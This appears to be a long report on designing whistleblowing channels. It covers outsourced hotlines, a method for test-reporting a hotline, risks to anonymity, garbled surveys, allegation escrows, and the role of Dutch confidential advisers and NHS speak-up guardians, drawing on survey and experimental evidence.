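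Fraud examiners and auditors tend to think more highly of outside lines. In ACFE and The IIA's survey, 39 per cent of respondents whose employers used only internal staff rated the programme very or extremely effective. The figure was 47 per cent where staff shared the work with an outside company and 54 per cent where the outside company did all of it. But these are opinions, many of them from people who help run the programmes, and the survey did not measure how many employees reported. The gap was wider between organisations with a dedicated fraud department (53 per cent) and those without one (35 per cent). Outside lines may get higher ratings only because the organisations that use them tend to spend more on the whole programme.

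ASIC counted reports at the companies it studied, around 82 per cent of which had authorised an outside provider to receive them. Companies with a provider had higher reporting rates, but the difference nearly disappeared once ASIC accounted for which reporting channels each company offered. ASIC suggests that such companies are more likely to have a dedicated web page and hotline, which the provider often runs.

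If a company had no web page until it hired a provider, the extra reports that come through the page are a benefit of hiring one. ASIC's adjustment removes that benefit, so this result does not show that providers achieve nothing. The comparison better fits a company that already has a good web page and hotline and is considering handing them over. Such a company should not expect many more reports, although only about 24 companies in the sample had no outside recipient, too few to rule out a modest effect.

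In *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards on intentions to anonymously report fraud*, Kaplan, Pany and colleagues (2009) first compared an outside line that had strong safeguards with an internal line that had weaker ones. To their surprise, participants were more willing to report a fraud to the internal line. In a second experiment, only the operator differed, and participants again preferred the internal line. Janet Samuels, one of the researchers, and Kelly Richmond Pope later offered an explanation in Journal of Accountancy's *Are organizations hindering employee whistleblowing?* (2014). They wrote that employees would rather report wrongdoing to their organisation than to outsiders, and that an outside operator feels like an outsider even when it works for the company.

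Other experiments favour outside lines in particular circumstances. In *Under which conditions are whistleblowing "best practices" best?*, Zhang, Pany and Reckers (2013) tested 130 evening MBA students. They found, according to Scherbarth and Behringer's review of 45 studies, *Whistleblowing systems* (2021), that an outside line could help where the company had responded badly to an earlier report, and that it made less proactive people more willing to come forward. In a 2015 experiment with 369 undergraduates, also covered by the review, Gao, Greenberg and Wong-on-Wing found that an outside line weakened the bystander effect, the tendency to stay silent when others also know about the problem. They argued that outside lines may work better for junior employees, who have more reason to fear retaliation.

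Scherbarth and Behringer count two studies for internal channels and two for external ones, and conclude that the findings are unclear. But the second study they count for internal channels compared internal auditors with external auditors, who do not run hotlines. Without that study, the experiments conflict less. People may prefer to tell their own organisation unless they have a reason to distrust it. An outside line can make retaliation seem less likely, which will persuade employees who stay silent out of fear. It does little for the engineer who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that anyone will act. If she doubts that a call centre can explain a brake test to her company, she may think the chance is even lower.

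The participants in these experiments were all students imagining a situation, and people say they would report much more often than they actually do. The experiments are therefore more useful for suggesting what might matter to employees than for predicting how many will call.

In 1999, the management scholar Linda Treviño and her colleagues advised companies to "keep responsibility for reporting and investigation in-house". Soltes, who quotes this advice, observes that companies have done nearly the opposite. However, most companies have outsourced only the reporting. A company can still follow the more important half of the advice by having its own staff investigate and respond to reports while a provider takes the calls.

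Samuels and Pope recommend presenting the outside line as part of the company and as its preferred way of receiving reports, with regular reminders. In figures they cite from the Ethical Leadership Group, a consultancy, lines with names such as "Hotline" or "Alert Line" receive about 4 calls a year per 1,000 employees, and those called "Open Line" or "Help Line" about 23. Requests for advice may account for much of the difference, and companies that choose friendlier names may be friendlier in other ways. Still, changing a name costs almost nothing, and an engineer who is unsure what an odd date means may be more willing to ring a help line.

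### What happened when Soltes wrote to the hotlines

To find out how reporting lines work in practice, Soltes randomly selected 250 companies from a list of 685 large and medium-sized publicly traded American companies. He looked up each company's reporting details, usually in its code of conduct, and tried every telephone and web line he could reach. He couldn't test 19 companies, some because they kept the details behind a staff login. Forty-nine of the other 231 had at least one obstacle to reporting.

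Most of the obstacles were on web-based reporting lines. The companies were at fault for links that led to a provider's generic page, and the host was at fault for dead reporting pages. Both problems are easy to miss when the line is outsourced, because the provider sees only the reports that arrive and the company may assume the provider is checking the links.

Soltes then wrote his four inquiries. He asked experienced compliance officers to review the drafts, which they found too precise and tidy to pass for real ones. In the final versions:

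- a city council member who might influence zoning decisions wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school
- an employee was worried about the practice of holding back invoices
- an employee had seen a photograph of a co-worker at a neo-Nazi rally and was afraid to work with that person
- an employee who did not drink for religious reasons saw colleagues who drank with a client being assigned to the client's account

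Soltes asked for guidance because an outsider can see whether a company answers a question, whereas a company that investigates an allegation may never tell anyone the result. His university's lawyers worried about fraudulent misrepresentation, so he reduced the legal risk by describing conduct that was still pending, using words such as "suppose", and agreeing not to publish the companies' names.

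Each inquiry went out only by web form or email, so it reached about 160 companies rather than 250. Companies closed 64 of the 638 messages without a reply or left them unanswered for two weeks. The first non-automated reply took 4.7 days on average.

The replies were prompt but inconsistent. Most companies wanted more information before saying whether they could lend the car park to the school, but 46 gave a definite answer without it, and just over half of those said yes. One said that the loan would make the company a good neighbour, while another said that its anti-bribery policy specifically prohibited it. On the invoices, one compliance office warned of "a form of financial fraud" and another saw "nothing wrong with this practice" provided that the accounts recorded the expense. Soltes had left the invoice question vague, so both replies may be defensible. Of the replies signed by a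 named person, 18 per cent called the matter serious, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

The test shows that most large companies read what arrives through their web forms and mailboxes, but it did not examine their investigations. Soltes left out small companies, which are less likely to have compliance departments, so the results reveal little about them. Only one company in the sample ran its own web form, so the test can't show whether outside providers do better than in-house staff.

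### How to send a test report

An organisation can run a similar test on its own line and follow the report much further than Soltes could. Few organisations seem to check their lines thoroughly, as only 39 per cent of the programmes in ACFE and The IIA's survey undergo formal audits. The following procedure adapts Soltes's method.

1. The chair of the audit committee authorises the test in writing and tells as few people as possible. Whoever runs the line should not know the date. The authorisation protects the tester from an accusation of making a false report.
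2. The tester starts where an employee would, with the code of conduct, the intranet and the poster in the canteen, and tries every number, link and address in every language offered. An email address needs a real message, because a bounce is the only sign that it is dead.
3. The tester writes a short, slightly untidy report about something that could happen at the company, without accusing a real person, and prepares answers to the usual questions about place, date and frequency. It should be easy to misfile. A skipped safety test mentioned alongside a complaint about a rude supervisor would do well.
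4. The tester submits the report by web form and, on another day, by telephone, then compares what the caller said with what the company received.
5. A separate report about "a member of the executive team" checks whether the provider uses the alternative route. The audit committee chair should receive it, and the software's access log should show that no executive opened it.
6. The tester returns with the case number after a few days and again after two weeks, notes when a person first replied and whether the questions made sense, and answers at least one of them.
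7. The chair ends the test before anyone questions staff or spends much on an investigation, tells the people who handled it, and removes it from the year's figures so that it does not inflate the reporting rate.

Staff who know that tests happen must still treat every report as real, because a genuine one may look as odd as a test. The company should repeat the test every year and whenever it changes its provider, website or telephone system.

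A few successful tests do not prove that a line is reliable. A dead link fails every time, so one attempt will find it, but a careless operator may mishandle only some calls. If one call in five goes wrong at random, a single test call has an 80 per cent chance of missing the problem, and ten calls still have an 11 per cent chance of missing it.

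## Letting people report anonymously or in confidence

An engineer who believes the reporting line works may still worry that her manager will find out she used it. Reporting anonymously or in confidence lowers that risk but does not remove it.

### How a hidden identity leaks

An office phone system may log which extension called the hotline, and the company network may log which computer opened the reporting page. A hotline provider that withholds callers' numbers can't erase these logs, because the company holds them. An attached document often stores its author's name, and a photograph can store when and where it was taken. An employee can avoid most of these traces by using her own phone away from the office network and typing her report directly into the form.

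Writing style is harder to disguise. A manager who has read someone's emails for years may recognise her favourite phrases or her habit of numbering every point. Telephone operators remove many of these clues when they summarise a call, as do case handlers when they give the investigator a paraphrase instead of the original text.

Neither precaution helps if the facts she reports point to her. Only four people at the lift-brake company ever open batch records, and one of them is the manager who signed the false one. If she reports that the March batch was recorded as passing its test while the rig was in pieces, he has three suspects, or two if one of them was on leave all spring. If the records system logs who opens each file, he may be able to find out within a minute who looked at the March batch last week.

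He doesn't need proof to retaliate, either. If he thinks the engineer is twice as likely to complain as each of her two colleagues, he will put the chance that she complained at 50 per cent, which may be enough for him to give her the worst shifts. He may also punish the wrong person. By contrast, if 200 warehouse workers could have seen pallets leaving by the back gate, an anonymous report about the theft gives the thief very little evidence of who made it.

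Some anonymous reporters can be identified because they have already raised the concern in person. Most people who speak up tell their manager first, and a manager who then reads an anonymous report of the same concern will soon work out who wrote it. Other reporters face a determined search, as when the chief executive of Barclays tried to identify the writer of an anonymous letter. Before a reporter submits, an intake form should therefore ask how many people know the facts and whether she has already discussed them with anyone, so that she can still leave out a detail.

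Unlike an anonymous report, a confidential one depends on the people who know the reporter's name keeping it secret. Suppose five people learn the name during an investigation and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 23 per cent. With two people it is about 10 per cent, so the company should tell as few people as possible and keep a written list of who knows.

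For the brake engineer, a confidential report is probably still the better choice. Anonymity would give her little protection anyway, and a recipient who knows her name can watch for retaliation, warn her before the investigation starts and ask which details would expose her. The investigator can then request twenty batch records, including the March one, as if for a routine check. If she reports anonymously and her manager later moves her to night shifts, the company may not connect the move with her report. But she needs a recipient she can trust, and if the only one available socialises with her manager, she should report anonymously.

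### What two-way messaging repairs

An investigator cannot ask the writer of an anonymous letter for more information. Some channels solve this by having a provider issue a case number and password, which let the reporter and the investigator exchange messages. The reporter can add documents, correct a misunderstanding and find out whether anyone has acted, without giving her name. About 86 per cent of the Australian companies that ASIC surveyed had a channel for this kind of exchange.

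Most anonymous reporters never log back in after filing a report. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, reporters returned at least once for 31 per cent of anonymous reports in 2025, up from 26 per cent in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36 per cent. These figures include reporters who only checked for news, so the share who answered a question may be lower. Some people probably lose the password, and others log in too early, find nothing and give up. The company can help by giving the reporter a date when a question or an update will be waiting, and keeping to it.

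Messaging does not prevent the details in a report from identifying an anonymous reporter, and it can make identification easier. Each answer about which rig or shift was involved narrows the group of people who could have written the report. An investigator should explain why a detail matters and let the reporter decline to give it.

### How many reports are anonymous, and how many prove true

At a typical organisation, more than half of reports are anonymous. The median share at NAVEX's clients was 55 per cent in 2025, and the companies in ASIC's sample averaged over half among reports that qualified for legal protection. Across all reports to NAVEX's clients, the anonymous share was only about 28 per cent, because the clients with the most reports tend to receive a smaller share anonymously. The share also varies greatly by route, with NAVEX medians of 71 per cent for web forms, 50 per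 cent for hotlines and 3 per cent for other routes, which are mostly conversations. These figures cover only people who used formal channels, so they overstate how often employees in general hide their names.

In ASIC's sample, companies with a smaller share of anonymous reports tended to have higher reporting rates. The median rate was 0.75 where no more than a quarter of reports were anonymous and 0.49 where more than three quarters were, though the groups were small, with nine companies in one and twelve in the other. Employees who trust their company may be more willing both to report and to give their names, so the result is not a reason to discourage anonymous reporting.

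Anonymous reports are less likely to be substantiated. NAVEX gives a median substantiation rate of 34 per cent for anonymous reports and 50 per cent for named ones. Part of this gap may come from the kinds of issue people report anonymously. The table shows NAVEX's 2025 figures for some categories, pooled across all clients.

| Subject of report | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
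| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Misuse of company assets | 21% | 74% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |

People more often report anonymously when the complaint is about how someone treated them, and an investigator may be unable to confirm such a complaint without another witness. A missing laptop or a leaked customer file leaves better evidence. Retaliation is an exception to the pattern, as 31 per cent of reports were anonymous and only 16 per cent were substantiated. A fair test of how anonymity affects substantiation would compare named and anonymous reports on the same subject.

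NAVEX also leaves out cases that closed with "insufficient information", which probably has the opposite effect, because investigators are more likely to lack enough information when they can't identify the reporter. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 anonymous reports and 10 of every 100 named ones closed this way. The company would then confirm 24 of every 100 anonymous reports and 45 of every 100 named ones, a wider gap than 34 against 50.

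Even so, at the median organisation about a third of the anonymous reports that investigators could resolve were at least partly true. Whether anonymity is worth having depends on what those reporters would otherwise have done. The company gained a report from each person who would have stayed silent, but lost information from each person who would have given their name.

### Whether an anonymous route draws people away from named ones

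In *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, Kaplan and Schultz (2007) tested this with evening MBA students who had, on average, more than eight years of work experience. Everyone read about the same three incidents and rated how likely they would be to report each one, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). Some could report only to management or internal audit, while others could also use an anonymous hotline run by an outside company. The researchers analysed the answers of the 73 students who correctly remembered whom the internal auditors reported to.

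| Incident | Would tell management, no hotline | Would tell management, hotline available | Would use the hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A division manager counts next quarter's sales early | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| A purchasing manager seems to pay fictitious suppliers | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| A consultant denies that a new system failed its tests | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

Across the three incidents, students' average willingness to tell management fell from 5.6 to 4.8 when a hotline was available. Their willingness to tell internal audit also fell in the two fraud cases. The hotline seemed much safer to students, who rated the personal harm from reporting at 3.7 on a nine-point scale if the report was anonymous and 6.6 if it was named.

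Kaplan and Schultz also suggested that the hotline lowered reporting overall, because its score of 4.6 in the first case was below the 5.1 for management when there was no hotline. But the scores don't show this. Suppose half the students would certainly use the hotline and never tell management, while the other half would do the reverse. Each route would average 4, although every student would report. To find out whether overall reporting fell, the researchers would have needed to ask how likely each student was to report by any route.

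The consultant case shows that whether people want anonymity depends on who the wrongdoer is. Few students wanted the hotline in that case because the wrongdoer was an outsider and management was a natural place to go. In the two fraud cases, the wrongdoer was the observer's own boss. The false brake record is like the fraud cases, so an engineer who would readily tell her manager about a dishonest supplier may still want to report the record anonymously. An organisation can let people report with or without a name and explain what it can do better when it has one.

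### When directors discount an unsigned report

People who decide whether to investigate a report may also take it less seriously if it is anonymous. According to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds*, the accounting scholars James Hunton and Jacob Rose gave 83 experienced audit committee members an allegation that executives had manipulated the accounts. The directors found the allegation less credible when it was anonymous and committed fewer resources to investigating it, especially when it threatened their own reputations. Rose argued that anonymity gave directors an excuse to dismiss what they did not want to hear, and that someone independent should assess such reports.

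This experiment needs more caution than most because in 2014 Bentley University, Hunton's employer at the time of the study, concluded that he had fabricated data for two other papers. Journals have since retracted more than thirty of his articles. The finding about credibility has some separate support, as Samuels and Pope, in Journal of Accountancy, cite a study of 84 chief audit executives and their deputies with similar results. The finding about directors' reputations is plausible but not established.

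Some discounting of anonymous reports is reasonable because they are substantiated less often. But if a named allegation has a 50 per cent chance of proving true and an anonymous one 34 per cent, the anonymous one still deserves about two thirds of the weight. If the allegation is that a safety test on lift brakes never happened, either probability is high enough to justify checking the test record. Discounting can also be self-confirming, because investigators who expect little from anonymous reports will look less hard, substantiate fewer and conclude that they were right.

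Samuels and Pope recommend that investigators follow the same steps for every report, with a superior checking their work. They would also give the audit committee a list of all allegations and findings, without saying which were anonymous. Directors who ask for more detail should still get it. This is easy to arrange and directly addresses the bias, but the list comes too late if someone has already closed the case without investigating.

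### Turning some "no" answers into "yes"

A company can also protect people by adding random errors to its records. Suppose it asks 1,000 workers whether their supervisor has threatened them in the past year. Software records every "yes" as given but changes a random 20 per cent of the "no" answers to "yes". Economists call this hard garbling. A supervisor who gets hold of the records can't tell whether a "yes" was the worker's own answer or a change made by the software.

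The company can still work out how many workers said "yes". Let *t* be the share who did and *q* the chance that the software changes a "no". The records will contain all the genuine complaints plus a fraction *q* of everyone else:

observed share = *t* + *q* × (1 − *t*).

Rearranging gives

*t* = (observed share − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.2 and 36 per cent of the recorded answers are "yes", the true share is (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 workers, 200 complained and the software recorded 160 of the other 800 as "yes" too, making 360. Each recorded "yes" therefore has a 200/360, or 56 per cent, probability of being genuine.

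The protection weakens as the problem becomes more common. If only 5 per cent of workers have a complaint, a recorded "yes" has a 21 per cent chance of being genuine. If 60 per cent have one, the chance is 88 per cent, and the worker has almost no deniability left.

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel explain in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* why an organisation might want this uncertainty. In their model, a wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate if anyone intervenes. If the organisation intervenes only after a complaint, he can infer from any intervention that someone complained, so his threat is effective and people keep quiet. An organisation that responds too eagerly to complaints can therefore end up receiving none. If it sometimes intervenes without a complaint, the wrongdoer learns less from each intervention.

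Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried garbling at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, where about 80 per cent of workers were women and more than 90 per cent of managers were men. They had good reason to doubt answers to direct questions, because in an earlier survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, 20 per cent reported witnessing physical harassment at work but only 1 per cent reported experiencing it.

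Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers, each randomly assigned to one of nine versions of the survey. The interviewers asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Some versions garbled the answers by keeping every "yes" but changing some "no" answers to "yes", and interviewers explained this to the workers who received them. Other versions added friendly conversation beforehand or left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Workers knew that senior management would see the overall results.

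| Harassment by line supervisor | Said "yes" when asked directly | Increase with garbling, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 | 0.4 to 8.7 |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 | 0.7 to 8.1 |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 | 1.0 to 8.6 |

The researchers calculated these increases after using the formula above to remove the false "yes" answers. Reports of physical and sexual harassment more than tripled, though the wide intervals leave the size of the effect uncertain. Friendly conversation and leaving out team details had no clear effect. In a 2022 draft, Boudreau and colleagues had credited leaving out team details with a large rise in reports of physical harassment, which is another reason to wait for a repeat of the experiment. The researchers also assumed that nobody complained falsely. That is reasonable for a single survey, but workers who learn that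 complaints have consequences might start using them against strict supervisors.

Garbling makes it hard to act against an individual. If seven members of a team answer and none has a complaint, the software will still record three or more complaints about 15 per cent of the time, assuming it changes each answer independently. A company can't dismiss a supervisor on that evidence, but it could send him on a course, look more closely at his team or survey it again. Boudreau and colleagues suggest starting with mild consequences and enough garbling to make people willing to complain, then strengthening the consequences without letting the reports reveal more about any one worker.

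### Holding a report until a second one arrives

Many people would be willing to complain if they knew they were not the only one. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes letting them deposit an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only after receiving a set number of allegations against the same person. If the threshold is two, an employee who has been harassed knows that nobody will read her report until someone else has accused the same manager.

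She also doesn't know whether hers is the first allegation or the one that triggers release. This makes the reports more believable, because people who deposit similar accounts without knowing of each other can't be copying. Ayres and Unkovic would let her withdraw at any time and complain openly, which matters because some reports will never be matched. They warn that an escrow could do harm by holding back complaints that people would otherwise have made directly. They argue that it is most useful when people are under-reporting and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing.

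According to *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018), thirteen American universities were using such a system, Project Callisto, for reports of sexual assault. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. People who look up a reporting website are probably closer to reporting already, so the system may not have caused the whole difference. Users of existing escrows have to trust a single organisation with all their secrets, and the paper proposes a cryptographic design that removes this dependence.

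The chance of a match rises quickly with the number of people harmed. Suppose each victim has an independent 50 per cent chance of depositing a report. A manager with one victim is then never exposed, one with two victims has a 25 per cent chance of exposure, and one with five has an 81 per cent chance. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* reports that victims in the Bangladeshi factories were often the only person on their team to report a given kind of harassment. An escrow that matched reports within teams would have missed many of them.

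Offenders may adapt, too. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, modelled a system that adds up accusations and punishes severely. In their model, offenders behave so that when one witness has something to report, the other is less likely to. A victim who expects no support from another witness has less reason to come forward, and the reports that do arrive become almost useless as evidence.

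### When only one person has noticed

Garbling and escrow both depend on more than one person being able to report the problem. If a supervisor threatens people, there are many workers to survey, and perhaps several will deposit a report. But the false brake record may have only one witness. Her report would sit unread in escrow while the company shipped brakes, and a second report might come only after an accident. An escrow that accepts safety concerns should forward them at once, and tell reporters so before they deposit one.

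A garbled survey would not help her much either. With only three engineers to ask, a single "yes" could easily have come from the software. It also would not include the batch number, so the company would have to check every record to find the false one.

But checking records at random gives her some of the same protection. Suppose a company has 100 teams and receives reports about five of them in a year. If it inspects those five and a randomly chosen fifth of the other 95, only five of its 24 inspections follow a report. A manager whose records are inspected would then put the chance that someone reported him at about 21 per cent. The inspections must all look identical, and the random ones must be real. Unlike the changed answers in a survey, random inspections may also find false test records that nobody has reported.

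## Appointing confidential advisers

Employees can talk to a confidential adviser before deciding whether to report a concern. An engineer who finds one odd date on a test record, for example, may first want to ask whether the date matters, what would happen if she reported it and who would find out. The two best-documented versions of the role are the Dutch *vertrouwenspersoon*, who advises employees and usually leaves the reporting to them, and the Freedom to Speak Up guardian in England's National Health Service (NHS), who also takes their concerns forward.

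### What a Dutch adviser does

The role of confidential adviser began in the Netherlands in the 1980s, after a public debate about the sexual harassment of women at work. Since 2003 the law has also required public bodies to appoint advisers for suspected wrongdoing such as fraud. Around 90 per cent of Dutch organisations with more than 50 employees have an adviser, according to *Introducing a New Key Player in Internal Whistleblowing Procedures* (Hoekstra and colleagues, 2020). Of the advisers surveyed for that paper, 89 per cent dealt with both harassment and wrongdoing. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority, Huis voor Klokkenluiders, recommends this combination in its guide *Vertrouwenspersoon Integriteit in de Praktijk*, because the two problems often occur together and an adviser who handles both doesn't have to refer anyone to a colleague.

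If the brake engineer goes to see her company's adviser, he can ask her the questions an investigator would ask later, such as whether she saw the record herself, how she knows the rig was in pieces that day, and whether she has a document that someone else could check. She may realise that she needs the date of the repair, or remember that the company borrowed a rig that week. The adviser also explains the formal and informal ways of raising the issue, which is important because Dutch law protects people only if they report in the correct way.

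After speaking to a confidential adviser, an employee decides what to do. If she reports, the adviser can explain each stage of the investigation and check on her after it ends, since retaliation sometimes comes later. The adviser does not investigate, punish anyone or act as her lawyer. If her manager also wants an adviser, he should have a different one.

The adviser's other main task is to tell management about patterns. If four employees mention pressure to sign off tests and none of them wants to report it, he can warn management without naming them. A hotline would have no record of the problem because nobody reported it. Huis voor Klokkenluiders also expects him to report at least once a year to the employer and the works council, the elected body that represents staff. He gives the number of conversations and their themes but leaves out individual cases. The numbers have to be large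 enough that readers can't work out who spoke to him. For example, "one conversation about test records" would narrow the source to three people if the department concerned has only three engineers.

*Strengthening Internal Reporting Systems* (Klarenbeek and Van Eijbergen, 2023) found that Dutch confidential advisers put most of their effort into supporting reporters, often at the expense of informing staff and alerting management. An employer that gets only reassuring annual reports from its adviser should therefore ask how they spend their time.

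### How England's hospitals got guardians

Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands were severely neglected. The barrister Robert Francis chaired a public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, and reported in 2013 that the trust's board had not listened properly to patients or staff. The government then asked him to examine how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns. In his Freedom to Speak Up review of 2015, he recommended that every NHS organisation appoint someone staff could take concerns to, and that an independent national officer support these appointees.

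The National Guardian's Office opened in 2016 to lead and train these guardians. By 2026 there were more than 1,500, in NHS organisations, private healthcare companies and hospices, according to its *Annual Report* (2026). They help each concern get a suitable and timely response and make sure the person who raised it hears the outcome. They also work with managers to address whatever discourages staff from speaking up.

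The difference from the Dutch role matters most to employees who doubt that anyone will act. An adviser can help the engineer write a clearer report, which may slightly improve the chance that someone acts on it. A guardian can ask the head of quality what he has done about the March batch, and ask again the following week. But a guardian who negotiates with managers all year needs to stay on good terms with them, so an employee may wonder how firmly the guardian will press them.

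### Choosing the person

An employer can appoint one of its own staff as a confidential adviser or hire an outsider. An internal adviser knows the organisation and is familiar to employees. Some employees see an outsider as more independent, while others find an outsider too remote. External advisers usually have more experience because they work for several organisations. Huis voor Klokkenluiders recommends having both. In a firm of 20 people who all answer to the owner, probably only an outsider could keep what an employee says secret from the owner.

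Organisations also have to decide how much time to give the adviser. Of the advisers Hoekstra and colleagues surveyed, 42 per cent spent less than four hours a month on the role and another 30 per cent spent between four and eight. Only 13 per cent had more than five conversations a year about possible wrongdoing, while 32 per cent had more than five about harassment and similar behaviour. About one in five said they did not get enough cases to develop the skills they needed.

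Appointing more advisers leaves each one with fewer cases to learn from. If employees bring 24 cases a year, twelve advisers will handle two each on average, while three will handle eight each. But a larger group gives employees a better chance of finding someone they trust, and lets an adviser hand over a case that involves a friend. Most medium-sized companies would do better with three or four advisers whom everyone has heard of than with a dozen who are merely listed on the intranet. Advisers can make up for a shortage of cases by practising on invented ones and discussing difficult ones with advisers at other organisations.

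A full-time post makes sense only where there is enough work. The English guardians handled an average of about 25 cases each in 2025/26, and each case may need several meetings. Full-time advisers have no other manager competing for their time, and their independence is easier to protect. But at a company with 24 conversations a year, a full-time adviser would have little to do, and a part-time adviser with a fixed number of protected hours is more sensible.

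Some jobs conflict with the role of confidential adviser. A human resources officer who hears the engineer's worries may later have to prepare her dismissal. A compliance officer who learns about a false test record has a duty to act on it, even if the engineer only wanted advice. Huis voor Klokkenluiders also advises against appointing senior executives, board members, works council members, company lawyers, integrity officers or internal investigators. Nevertheless, about a third of the advisers in the survey by Hoekstra and colleagues held a job that might conflict with the role.

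The adviser must also be able to bypass executives who don't want to hear bad news. In England, organisations name an executive or a non-executive director to lead on speaking up, and the guardian can work with that person. A company elsewhere could let its adviser call the chair of the audit committee without permission. The adviser would need this if a concern were about the chief executive, or if management had ignored two warnings about the same laboratory.

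Advisers can suffer for doing the job well. In the Dutch survey, 11 per cent thought the role could harm their careers, and 10 per cent had at some point considered giving it up because they felt unsafe. A quarter felt lonely in the role. Hoekstra and colleagues recommend that employers promise advisers in writing, for example in the letter of appointment, that they will be protected from retaliation. Dutch law now protects advisers who have been involved in a whistleblowing report, but a part-time adviser who is never promoted may find it hard to prove that the role was the reason.

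### When an adviser has to break confidence

An adviser can't promise complete secrecy. Dutch law requires everyone to report the most serious crimes, such as murder, and requires civil servants to report offences such as corruption and embezzlement by officials. According to Huis voor Klokkenluiders, an adviser who hears of such a crime should tell the employee about the duty to report it and make sure that the employer gets the information and reports it to the authorities. If the employee won't tell the employer, the adviser must, without naming the employee unless necessary.

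An adviser may also break confidence when a very important interest is at stake, such as a threat to life. A lift with untested brakes might well qualify, so the engineer could set off an investigation just by asking for advice. Huis voor Klokkenluiders suggests that the adviser first consult another adviser. The adviser should also warn the employee before breaking confidence, unless there is a good reason not to, such as a secret police inquiry.

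She needs to know all this before she says anything that commits her. But only half of the advisers surveyed by Hoekstra and colleagues explained the limits in every first conversation, and 32 per cent did not explain them. About 15 per cent had broken confidence at least once. An adviser who skips the warning may hear a fuller story, but he lets the employee take a risk she doesn't know about. He could instead begin by explaining the limits and inviting her to describe the problem without names, dates or batch numbers.

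Dutch advisers also have no legal privilege, so if a judge asks who came to see them and what that person said, they have to answer. An employee who expects a court case should talk to her own lawyer, who does have this privilege.

An adviser can still effectively keep a reporter's name secret within the company. Huis voor Klokkenluiders describes an arrangement in which the adviser passes on the report and all later messages between the reporter and the organisation. For example, an investigator can ask an engineer through the adviser which rig she means, and only the adviser knows who she is. This gives her much of the protection of an anonymous report, though the facts may still point to her.

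### What the Dutch studies found

The largest Dutch study drew on interviews with 25 advisers in public organisations and a survey that the interior ministry commissioned in 2012. The questionnaire went to about 38,000 civil servants, and 7,543 completed it. Of the 2,035 who had suspected wrongdoing in the previous two years, 62 per cent had reported it. Among those who rated how their report was handled, 39 per cent were satisfied and 51 per cent were dissatisfied. The table gives the results for four kinds of recipient.

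| Who received the report | Number of reporters | Satisfied with the handling |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 803 | 40% |
| Confidential adviser | 112 | 43% |
| Integrity office or officer | 78 | 63% |
| Works council | 161 | 22% |

The small difference between advisers and supervisors could easily be due to chance. The result for integrity offices probably isn't, but employers that set one up may also take wrongdoing more seriously in other ways, which could explain the result.

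The researchers concluded that advisers work best as sounding boards and that someone else should receive formal reports. In the interviews, advisers said they spent most of their time listening, and many of their visitors needed only one conversation. If the adviser also receives formal reports, an employee can't easily ask him whether she has anything to report. This is a good argument, but the satisfaction figures don't test it because they cover people who had reported to an adviser, not those who only wanted advice.

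A third of the 137 advisers who answered the ministry's survey mistakenly believed that they should investigate wrongdoing themselves. Only 39 per cent of the advisers thought that people in their organisation could tell an adviser from the other places to report. Among civil servants, only 15 per cent were familiar with the compulsory whistleblowing procedure.

For the 2020 study, Hoekstra and colleagues held two focus groups with 15 advisers each and then surveyed advisers at a wider range of employers. They found 344 advisers through works council members, and 159 completed the questionnaire. Public bodies and large organisations were over-represented. The results are useful on advisers' hours, training and conflicting jobs, which advisers know about first-hand. They are less useful on how much employees trust advisers, because earlier research found that advisers overestimate that trust.

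None of these studies measured whether appointing an adviser makes employees more likely to report. Comparing employers with and without an adviser would be difficult among larger Dutch employers, since nearly all have one. It would be easier among small firms, and a new law could create an opportunity to do so.

In May 2023 the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a bill to require employers to appoint a confidential adviser, define the adviser's tasks and powers, and protect the adviser's employment (Eerste Kamer, *Gewijzigd voorstel van wet*, 2023). According to Huis voor Klokkenluiders, it would apply to employers with ten or more staff, but Klarenbeek and Van Eijbergen give the threshold as 50, which is the figure in the existing whistleblower law. The bill was still before the Senate on 9 September 2025, when the lower house chose a new member to defend it (Bosma, *Brief van de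 voorzitter van de Tweede Kamer der Staten-Generaal*, 2025).

Even if the Senate passes the bill, it may not help the brake engineer, because the adviser it requires is for harassment and other unwanted behaviour, not false test records. The existing law is closer to what she needs. It requires employers with 50 or more staff to let employees consult someone in confidence about suspected wrongdoing, though that person doesn't have to be an appointed adviser.

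### What the guardians' figures measure

Annual counts of guardians' cases in England go back to 2017/18. The table uses the National Guardian's Office publication *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data*, which includes the final figures for the year to March 2026.

| | 2017/18 | 2019/20 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,087 | 16,199 | 38,158 | 37,770 |
| Anonymous | 17.7% | 12.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
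| About patient safety or quality | 32.0% | 23.0% | 17.8% | 17.5% |
| Involving perceived retaliation | 5.1% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| People who gave feedback | – | 4,455 | 9,435 | 10,387 |
| Of those, would speak up again | – | 85.3% | 79.6% | 75.9% |

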